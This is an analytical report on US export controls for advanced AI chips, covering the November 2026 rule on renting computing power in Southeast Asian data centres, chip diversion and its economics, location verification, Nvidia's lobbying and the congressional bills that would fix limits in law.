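An exporter needs a licence to send an H200 to Shanghai because the chip is a controlled product going to a restricted destination. A Chinese customer that rents an H200 in Malaysia receives a service, and the chip stays in Malaysia. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about its rules, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly allowed a company to let foreigners use a program on its American server, as long as they could not download the program or receive its code.

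The first opinion came more than 13 years before the first controls on AI chips, and BIS left it in place when it wrote them. Whether those controls applied depended on who received the chips. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia but, on the usual reading of the rules, not to supply a Malaysian-owned one, even if all its customers were Chinese.

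The Institute for Security and Technology points out that owning chips can be cheaper and more predictable than renting them, and that a policy change can cut off a renter's access. Cloud providers already measure each customer's use for billing, and they can end access at any time. A late rule on renting should therefore do less lasting damage than a late rule on sales, because a customer loses the computing power when the provider ends the service and keeps only the models it has already trained.

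### Data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips at home turned to data centres in Southeast Asia (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). Malaysia gained most visibly, with nearly US$100 billion invested in its data centres since 2021 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved another RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) for 86 data centre and cloud projects, 35.2% of all the investment it approved (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

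Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Much of that capacity may not exist yet. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026) describes the 117 as approved projects, and maximum demand is the most a site may draw from the grid. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that, to lock in the price, operators may have contracted for more electricity than they needed, even at the risk of a penalty for not using it.

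The same person said that operators may have reserved half of this capacity for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the future capacity contracted in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new American rule. Both estimates come from this one anonymous source. Malaysian data centres also serve social media, online shops and American cloud companies, so Chinese demand for AI chips explains only part of the boom.

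### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the number of chips that data centres in most countries could import, but BIS never enforced it. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would instead amend the 2018 export control law to cover cloud computing services. Similar earlier bills did not become law.

BIS made a smaller change in January 2026, when it began considering licences for H200 sales to China. Applicants had to disclose who would use the chips remotely and prevent unauthorised outsiders from doing so. For these licences only, BIS was already regulating access as well as shipment.

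On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance restated the 2023 requirement and allowed bona fide data centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". It did not address Chinese companies that rented chips from foreign owners, so the main gap stayed open for almost six more months.

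The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that a rule on rented computing was nearly ready, so operators and their customers had some warning before BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule adds two licence requirements. The first applies worldwide and depends on who will use the computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider applications case by case. The second covers all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS regards as having "a higher-than-normal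 risk of diversion".

US-headquartered companies do not need the second kind of licence for their data centres in the five countries, as long as monthly reports to BIS cover them. They still need the first kind if they serve large Chinese customers. The table shows how the two requirements combine for new chips.

| Data centre | Large Chinese customers? | Licence before the rule? | Licence under the rule? |
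|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Yes | No, on the usual reading | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | No | No | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Yes | No, on the usual reading | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | No | No | No, with monthly reports |
| German-owned, in Germany | Yes | No, on the usual reading | Yes |
| German-owned, in Germany | No | No | No |

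An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so under the threshold of 12,000,000 a data centre can use up to 757 of them to serve Chinese customers without a licence. With servers and cooling, each chip uses perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, so 757 would draw about one megawatt, a very small part of Malaysia's 23,500 megawatts. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so its limit is 333 chips. The Chinese developer Moonshot discussed renting a European cluster of more than 8,000 Blackwell chips, which would be about 24 times the threshold.

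Chinese companies can still run models and train moderately large ones below that limit, but training a leading model would be slow. If 757 H200s run at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they perform about 5.2 × 10²² operations a day. At that rate, they would need about 193 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

The Institute for Security and Technology had warned in February that customers could get around any such threshold by dividing their work among smaller rentals. The rule partly addresses this by counting "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator may therefore exceed the limit even if none of its sites does so alone. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power for Chinese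 customers separate from the rest.

The rule also applies to chips after their sale. A data centre that bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it later offers those chips to Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it bought them second-hand. The rule still covers an American chip inside a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

An exception covers commercial recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exception protects a large, ordinary business of companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but it will be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train a language model. Checking what a customer is computing requires much more information than counting the chips it has rented.

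Data centres that already served large Chinese customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so, or "face future export restrictions". At BIS's average processing time in 2025, an operator that applied on the first day would get a decision four weeks before the deadline, but many exporters have reported much longer waits.

BIS also made claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about whether earlier projects that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. The 2023 requirement applied to chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If a Malaysian operator bought chips to fulfil a contract with a Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were "for" that tenant. The operator could reply that BIS had twice said in writing that its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity. If BIS took the stricter view, operators could face penalties for business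 that they and their lawyers had thought was legal.

Data centres inside the United States remain harder to cover, because the rule applies to exports and later transfers abroad, and a chip installed in Texas has not left the country. Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on renting but not abandoned it. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology thought it "quite doable" to attach conditions to chips sent abroad, but legally harder to restrict foreigners' use of chips in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority to restrict that use.

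### Responses to the rule

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. The committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes him as saying that China had used such loopholes "for years", which is also an admission that the rule was late.

Investors in Malaysia reacted within a day. Shares in MN Holdings fell as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant in Johor, the centre of the Malaysian boom, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not withdrawn their capital, and that projects that depend on Chinese customers could have trouble finding funding. Companies asked for guidance on the licences, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

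The exemption for American companies may change who builds the next data centres. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia by filing reports, but a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor has to apply for a licence and wait, even if it has no Chinese customers. When chip rents are rising, as they were in autumn 2026, even a two-month delay costs money. The rule thus protects American companies' sales of computing power in the region while restricting Nvidia's chip sales to their competitors.

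The Malaysian government cooperated at first. On 18 November Johari told operators to comply, asked Washington for clarification and said the authorities were investigating alleged re-exports. By 1 December it was more critical. Johari told parliament that officials could not enforce the American rules without records of who was importing the chips, and asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

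Anwar's distinction matters because most of the new licences in Malaysia apply to non-American companies. He cannot cancel the requirement, since American law applies to the chips wherever they go. But BIS needs local help to inspect data centres and trace shipments. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower export-control status. These threats may persuade a government to cooperate, or make it more interested in Chinese suppliers. China and the United States are both large investors in Malaysia, so its government has reason to avoid choosing between them.

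China's Ministry of Commerce had already objected to the guidance of 31 May, accusing the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the supply of semiconductors. Trade lawyers and people in the industry told Liu that the guidance would have much less effect than the argument over it suggested, because the restriction was not new. The November rule goes further because it covers Chinese companies that own no chips abroad.

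The Institute for Security and Technology expects that if renting becomes harder while some chips remain obtainable, companies will try to buy chips instead, which could increase smuggling. They could also rent from providers in places where enforcement is weaker. China will therefore lose less computing power from the rule than its companies were renting.

### How much diversion there is

A rented chip stays where the exporter sent it, whereas diversion illegally moves a chip from a permitted buyer or country to a barred one. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. Nvidia's lawful revenue from China had averaged about $4.3 billion every three months over the previous year, so the illegal trade would have been nearly a quarter as large.

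Multiplying the three-month figure by four to get a yearly total would be risky, because the United States had halted H20 sales for most of that period and Chinese buyers had fewer legal choices than usual. The dollar value is also hard to convert into a number of chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips, but only about 22,000 if buyers paid a 50% premium for smuggled chips.

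The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, could change the estimates considerably. American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating it when, on 24 November 2026, the United States added it and six related entities in the region to the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, refers to reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. If a tenth of them did, Megaspeed's share alone would exceed the estimate for the three months of 2025.

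Malaysia's investment authority told data centres not to host or serve the seven listed companies. Officials could do this quickly because they knew which companies to name, but they had no list of the country's other chip importers.

### From the offence to the charge

In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports began in October 2022, the month of the first chip rules and 34 months before the charges, and continued until July 2025.

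A buyer gets most of a chip's value in 34 months. In the earlier hypothetical case, where a chip's earnings fall by 30% a year, that is about 86% of its four-year value. A prosecution can stop further shipments and deter other sellers, but it does not recover this value.

On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The servers contained A100s, H100s and the RTX 5090, a gaming chip that Nvidia released in January 2025, so some of the alleged shipments took place at most about 20 months before the arrest. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators in both cases had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records.

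Cases like these establish a minimum amount of diversion only if the courts uphold the charges. More prosecutions could mean that smuggling has increased or that investigators have become better at finding it.

Responsibility also becomes harder to establish with each resale. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and server manufacturers are not liable for what later owners do unless the companies know a buyer intends to divert the chips. They must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable under American law too, but prosecutors must have them extradited to try them.

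### Why diversion pays

Diversion pays when buyers in China will give enough above the foreign price to cover the costs and the risk. Suppose a smuggler buys a chip for a price of 1 and spends a further share c on moving it. With probability q the authorities seize the chip and impose a penalty of F times its price. Otherwise the smuggler sells it for 1 + m. The expected profit is

(1 − q)(1 + m) − (1 + c) − qF

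and the trade pays if

m > (c + q + qF)/(1 − q)

The table assumes that moving the chip costs 10% of its price and that the penalty equals the price.

| Chance of being caught | Premium needed | Fewer chips for the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 17% |
| 10% | 33% | 25% |
| 20% | 63% | 38% |
| 30% | 100% | 50% |

Enforcement thus works like a tax. If the chance of seizure rises from 5% to 20%, a Chinese company with a fixed budget loses more than a third of its chips instead of a sixth. It may still buy smuggled chips, because they can earn more than they cost.

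In the earlier hypothetical, a buyer would pay up to 57% extra to avoid waiting a year, but would give up once the chance of seizure passed about 18%. A buyer that expected never to get the chip legally would pay more and keep trying to buy. Stricter enforcement therefore drives out the least eager buyers first, while the higher prices the rest pay keep attracting new sellers.

The calculation also explains why the date of an arrest matters. A charge that comes three years later adds to the expected penalty but does not recover the chips, and a smuggler worries less about a distant penalty than an immediate one. To raise q, the authorities need to find chips in transit or soon after they arrive.

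### Location verification

One way to find diverted chips sooner is to check their location remotely. A server at a known location sends the chip a request, the chip returns a response signed with its own secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip in southern China, about 2,500 kilometres from Johor, needs at least 25 milliseconds to respond to a server in Johor, while a nearby chip can respond in a few.

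The chip's computer and the network add delays to real answers, and the server has to allow for them, which makes its estimate less precise. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that early versions could locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but the result can be ambiguous near a border. The method also cannot find a chip in transit or unused in a warehouse.

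Avellar and Grunewald compare this with other checks that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. The ratings are their own.

| Check | What it tests | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay measurement | Location | High | Low |
| Visits to data centres | Location | High | High |
| Export documents | Location | Low | Low |
| Stricter customer checks | User | Medium | Low |
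| Audits of capacity given to cloud customers | Use | Medium | Fairly high |

Nobody yet uses delay measurement to enforce export controls, so its high rating is a forecast. Visits have a longer record but can also fail. A 2026 indictment accuses three people connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some still get past it. They also recommend combining methods, using delay measurements to identify suspicious sites and sending inspectors only to those. That would suit BIS, which is short of enforcement staff.

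Location checks don't reveal when a Chinese company is renting a chip in Johor, because the chip is still where it is supposed to be. To enforce the November rule, BIS has to know who cloud providers' customers are and how much computing power they receive, which requires customer checks and audits of the providers.

Nvidia already has software that can report which country a chip is in, though apparently only for Blackwell chips. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, customers decide whether to install it and can remove it, so it mainly helps honest owners keep track of their chips. The researchers instead propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package and having the chip stop computing until it passes its next check. In their simulations, the delays of honest answers varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to about 260 kilometres. The design would require new chips. It would also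 be able to stop them from computing, whereas Nvidia assures customers that it cannot use its own software to switch a chip off.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips. The draft allows checks through inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

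Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that chip tracking is feasible, despite the industry association's doubts. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the company's technical staff reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Nvidia's existing software supports his account, at least for identifying the country a chip is in. The association's doubts carry more weight on the harder technical question of whether a determined owner could defeat the check.

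The strength of the privacy objection depends on what the check collects. Monitoring cloud customers can reveal much more about them than a signal that gives only a chip's country reveals about its owner. Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group noted that if customers can split a job among ten clusters, officials may have to set the computing-power threshold ten times lower to catch it. Providers would then have to compare the payments, identities and working patterns of many lawful customers, including universities and start-ups. Other members replied that ordinary research uses far less computing power than leading models do, so a well-chosen threshold would affect few people.

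Foreign governments may also dislike an American system that reports on machines in their territory. The institute warns that stricter conditions can push countries to develop their own computing power. That would weaken the controls over time, because the United States can attach conditions only to chips that other countries still want to buy.

In mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three export control bills, giving the last approval needed. These are probably the same three bills, though Faisal focuses on another of them, the AI Overwatch Act, which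 would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill on 5 December, so location checks were still voluntary.

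## Why restrictions are loosened and tightened again

In 2025 the United States halted H20 sales to China, allowed them again and then agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. A year later Congress was preparing a law to ban Blackwell sales to China. The government made these reversals deliberately, so delays at BIS cannot explain them. A more probable explanation is who bears the cost of the controls and who can pressure the people who set them.

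### Who pays for research

Bloomfield and Gordon, two American law professors, trace the problem to a change in who finances technology. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of research and development (R&D) in the United States, and business paid for 33%. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production. The government barred leading companies from selling advanced products to the Soviet bloc, but the companies had little reason to object because the government was their customer and funded their research.

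By 2024 business paid for 75% of American R&D and the federal government for 19%. Federal purchases make up less than 1% of sales at companies such as Micron, Microsoft and Qualcomm, while Chinese orders accounted for more than a fifth of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. Export controls therefore now work like a tax on the companies that the United States relies on for its technological lead. Bloomfield and Gordon argue that governments find it hard to hurt those companies for long, so the law swings between strict and lax.

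However, since 1960 the government's share of research spending has fallen and the market that the controls close has become much larger, and the argument does not separate these two changes. American companies sold little to the Soviet Union in 1960, so they would have had little to lobby for even if they had paid for all their own research. If the size of the closed market matters more than who pays for research, controls should be fairly stable whenever that market is small. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia made only about 2% of its revenue from licensed chip sales to China, so it should have resisted the controls less than it did in 2025.

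Companies' silence kept the Cold War controls in force, but the controls may have been more stable than effective. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions, did not keep the Soviet Union from obtaining key technologies. It also concludes that the regime kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged defection. Bloomfield and Gordon, however, call the same effort largely successful.

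### The H20 in 2025

The April 2025 restriction left Nvidia with H20 chips that few customers outside China wanted. The company first expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and supply contracts, and eventually wrote off $4.5 billion. It forecast revenue of $45 billion for the following quarter and told investors that this would have been about $8 billion higher without the restriction. The restriction therefore cost Nvidia about 15% of its potential revenue for that quarter. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, lobbied the president for months, and in July the government told Nvidia that sales could resume.

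That sequence fits Bloomfield and Gordon's account, but the United States was also negotiating with China over rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven of these metals and of magnets made from them. Some carmakers ran short and halted production. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that the government had made the H20 part of its trade deal over magnets. If so, the reversal was a concession to China that also benefited Nvidia.

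China could evidently win concessions without Nvidia's lobbying, which can hardly explain why BIS loosened two other restrictions in 2025. BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software in July, and in November it suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce in which China suspended a further set of rare-earth controls.

The approval of the H200 is harder to explain as a concession to China. Trump announced it in December 2025, when the truce was already in force and the government no longer needed to make a new concession to keep rare earths flowing, although it may have wanted to protect the truce. That winter Nvidia also won a domestic dispute over chip exports. The Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast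 track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House removed the measure from the annual defence bill.

Nvidia's victory was less complete than it looked. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, maintains that BIS's H200 rule of January 2026 included the act's core principles, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026).

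The payments that Trump attached to the sales, 15% for the H20 in August 2025 and 25% for the H200, make more sense as a bargain with Nvidia than as concessions to China. Nvidia would keep 85% of H20 revenue that it would otherwise lose, and the government would earn money from exports that it had recently treated as a security risk. Taking a share of the sales gives the government a reason to keep approving them, regardless of what the chips can do. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence.

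Officials may also have agreed with Nvidia. Huang argues that licensed sales preserve American influence over China's AI market and that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees and wants the United States to sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines to make them. Both men have a commercial interest in the policy, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them. Lutnick defended the H20 decision in terms close to Huang's, so persuasion may partly explain what is usually attributed to pressure.

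Trade talks therefore probably decided the timing of the July reversal, and Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered more in December. The talks and the lobbying also overlapped when Trump took the chief executives of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla to Beijing in May 2026. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Chinese President Xi Jinping while the two leaders were meeting in September.

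### What the controls cost American companies

More American companies now have a stake in these rules. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. Economists have tried to measure the cost to companies in several ways, and their results appear to conflict.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts, examined what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on its lists. The researchers collected the announcements by hand, identifying 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes, and matched these to a database of suppliers and customers. They then compared each affected supplier with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry.

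The researchers measured the immediate cost by the "abnormal" change in a company's share price, the part that movements in the wider market do not explain. If a supplier's shares would normally have risen by 1% on a given day but fell by 1.5%, the abnormal change is −2.5%, which was the average the researchers found. Suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value and $130 billion in total, which implies about 150 suppliers. Bloomfield and Gordon put the total loss at more than $150 billion, but the study's February 2025 version gives $130 billion.

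Revenue, profitability and employment also fell at the affected suppliers, and banks tightened lending to them. Many suppliers dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. The suppliers found no replacements at home or in friendly countries in the following three years. But their capital spending did not fall significantly.

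Most of this evidence predates the strictest AI chip rules and concerns restrictions on named customers rather than performance thresholds. Nvidia also had customers waiting in 2026, unlike a supplier that loses one Chinese customer and cannot find another.

The largest figures come from *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), published by ITIF, which models a complete halt in American semiconductor sales to China, from AI chips to simple sensors. China bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them, so they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. These companies spend 17.7% of their revenue on R&D. Applying that share to the lost sales gives a fall in R&D of about $14 billion, or 24% of the industry's total.

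| Share of Chinese sales lost | Lost sales | Lost R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $76.7 billion | about $14 billion |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | about $7 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | about $3 billion |
| 10% | $7.7 billion | about $1 billion |

Long's model assumes the lost R&D, because it holds research spending at a fixed share of revenue. Long considers this cautious, since companies usually cut that share when their revenue falls. But the model also assumes that companies can't replace lost Chinese sales with other sales. Nvidia's revenue in the single quarter that ended in October 2026 was 1.5 times the whole industry's loss in the most extreme case. Long acknowledges that the actual controls are far narrower than that case. The 10% row, which represents restrictions on named companies, is closer to them.

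CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* followed the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock-market index of chip companies, in September 2024. It found, based mainly on R&D spending and patent filings, that the recent controls had not affected innovation.

A list of companies that belonged to an index in 2024 over-represents those that had prospered, and the AI boom was raising revenue across much of the industry. Research budgets kept growing, but they might have grown faster without the controls. The CSIS result therefore rules out only damage large enough to be visible during a boom.

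The three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. A company can lose sales in China and market value but keep its research budget because customers elsewhere are buying more. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the worst case as a "death spiral", in which lost revenue reduces research, which weakens products and reduces revenue further. It notes no sign of this so far in the Federal Reserve researchers' data, which show steady capital spending.

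The evidence supports the political part of Bloomfield and Gordon's argument better than the technological part. Losses of $130 billion give companies ample reason to lobby. But the claim that controls undermine the American lead depends on controls harming research, and neither study of real controls found a fall in long-term investment.

### Sales lost during a shortage

Another objection to the tax argument applies when chips are scarce. If factories are already making all the chips they can, a Chinese order raises the price other buyers pay without increasing the number of chips made. Closing the Chinese market then lowers Nvidia's profit somewhat, but factories make just as many chips and American buyers get more of them.

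Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run. But they reply that companies plan research and factories years ahead and, as economists have repeatedly found, invest more in invention when they expect a larger market. By the time a chip under design in 2026 goes on sale, the shortage may be over.

The size of this effect depends on how much China would add to the market. Huang's estimate was $50 billion a year, which would have raised Nvidia's sales in the autumn of 2026 by about 11%. Suppose the profit from a research project rises in proportion to sales. Closing China then makes a project unprofitable only if it would have earned back between 100% and about 111% of its cost with China open. A year earlier, when Nvidia's sales were half as large, the upper limit was 122%, so more projects would have been at risk.

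The reply is therefore right that there is a cost, but that cost is shrinking, at least for Nvidia. The reply applies better to Qualcomm, which made almost half its 2025 sales to companies headquartered in China. However, Qualcomm mainly sells phone chips, and the AI chip controls don't cover most of those.

### The turn of November 2026

Nvidia's political position collapsed within a few days in November 2026. Huang resigned on the 12th over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore chip buyer that the United States later put on its Entity List. American officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The affair mattered for policy because it raised the question of whether China had influenced the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. Representative John Moolenaar said the affair "shines a whole new light" on the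 debate over export controls (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).

Members of Congress also sought answers from the Commerce Department. Senator Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader, demanded to know whether anyone had told officials not to investigate because of Trump's relationship with Huang. Republican committee chairs asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, to appear on 3 December and Lutnick to testify on 10 December.

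Nvidia's board responded on 17 November by creating a committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times. The board reappointed Huang 11 days after the resignation. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reports that the company announced on 30 November that neoclouds would have to use a tool to verify who was using its advanced chips and where. Nvidia also promised to support congressional limits on chip transfers. It had previously let customers choose whether to use its location software, so the threat of legislation produced a safeguard before any law required it.

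Huang's appearances did not help the company. After House members interviewed Huang for 12 hours on 1 December, a Republican chair accused him of "willful blindness" and said he had recanted his position on smuggling to China (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" in the record, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Huang has told Congress that he shared no sensitive information. The Business Times reports that a federal indictment alleges Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

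Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, said on 3 December that the scrutiny had made tighter restrictions more likely in both Congress and the White House, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026). His point concerns the timing of restrictions more than their origin, since BIS had been working on its November rule on rented computing since at least February and the main chip bills had been before Congress for months. The scandal removed the opposition that had kept such bills out of the previous year's defence bill.

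The scandal also came when Nvidia had little to lose from tighter controls. If a similar scandal had broken in the summer of 2025, when Nvidia was losing $8 billion a quarter to the H20 restriction, the company would have had much more reason to keep fighting. The economic argument helps explain why Nvidia gave way so easily, though no one could have used it to predict when.

### Tax credits for lost sales

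To end the swings, Bloomfield and Gordon propose that the government tighten the controls and give the affected industries tax credits for research. Companies confident of the credits would have less reason to oppose the controls, and lower taxes on research would offset the loss of the Chinese market. Crosignani and colleagues similarly suggest policies that raise domestic demand for the restricted products.

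Replacing the lost research funding would take much less money than replacing the lost profit. If Nvidia could sell $50 billion of chips a year in China at its usual gross margin of about 75%, losing those sales would cost it about $37 billion a year in profit, before research and administrative costs. At the industry's average research spending of 17.7% of revenue, the same sales would fund about $9 billion of research. A $9 billion credit might therefore keep research at its old level but still leave shareholders with a large loss and a strong reason to lobby.

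Even the smaller credit would be difficult to calculate. During a shortage, Nvidia loses almost no sales by staying out of China, so a credit based on $50 billion would reward it for chips it sold to someone else. Nvidia would also lose sales if the Chinese government told companies not to buy American chips, but the controls would not have caused that loss. Companies claiming the credit would know much more about their lost sales than the tax authorities would, and would have reason to overstate them.

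Many voters would also ask why one of the world's richest companies should receive money for obeying the law. Bloomfield and Gordon concede this objection has some force. They answer that the government has previously designed R&D subsidies that raised research spending and not just profits, and that the alternative is controls that weaken the industry they are meant to protect.

A tax credit for chipmakers would also do nothing about retaliation. When China restricted magnet exports in 2025, the shortage disrupted production at American carmakers, and compensating Nvidia would not have prevented that. Trade talks probably determined when H20 sales to China were allowed again, so tax credits would leave in place one of the main reasons restrictions are loosened and tightened.

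### Limits set by Congress

Writing the limits into law would address both causes, because neither Nvidia nor China could get them lifted by persuading the president. The main attempt is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced on 19 December 2025, soon after Trump approved the H200. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the first version would have required the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20. Congress would then have had 30 days to review the sale, as it does with some arms exports.

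This kind of review gives Congress limited power to block a sale. Both chambers have to pass a resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members vote. In 2019 Congress passed three such resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

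Under a ban, a president who wants to allow the sale needs Congress to pass a new law. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that Mast's committee approved in January 2026 added a ban of at least two years on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that the act was also in the Senate's defence bill by July.

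On 8 December 2026 House leaders released the final text of the defence bill, which includes the act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on it that week. As of 9 December, neither chamber had passed it. The ban on Blackwell-class chips would now last at least 18 months. According to Banks's summary, before approving a licence for less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale will not reduce American supply, take up scarce factory capacity or give unauthorised users remote access. Each sale would need its own licence, so BIS could not give blanket approval for exports.

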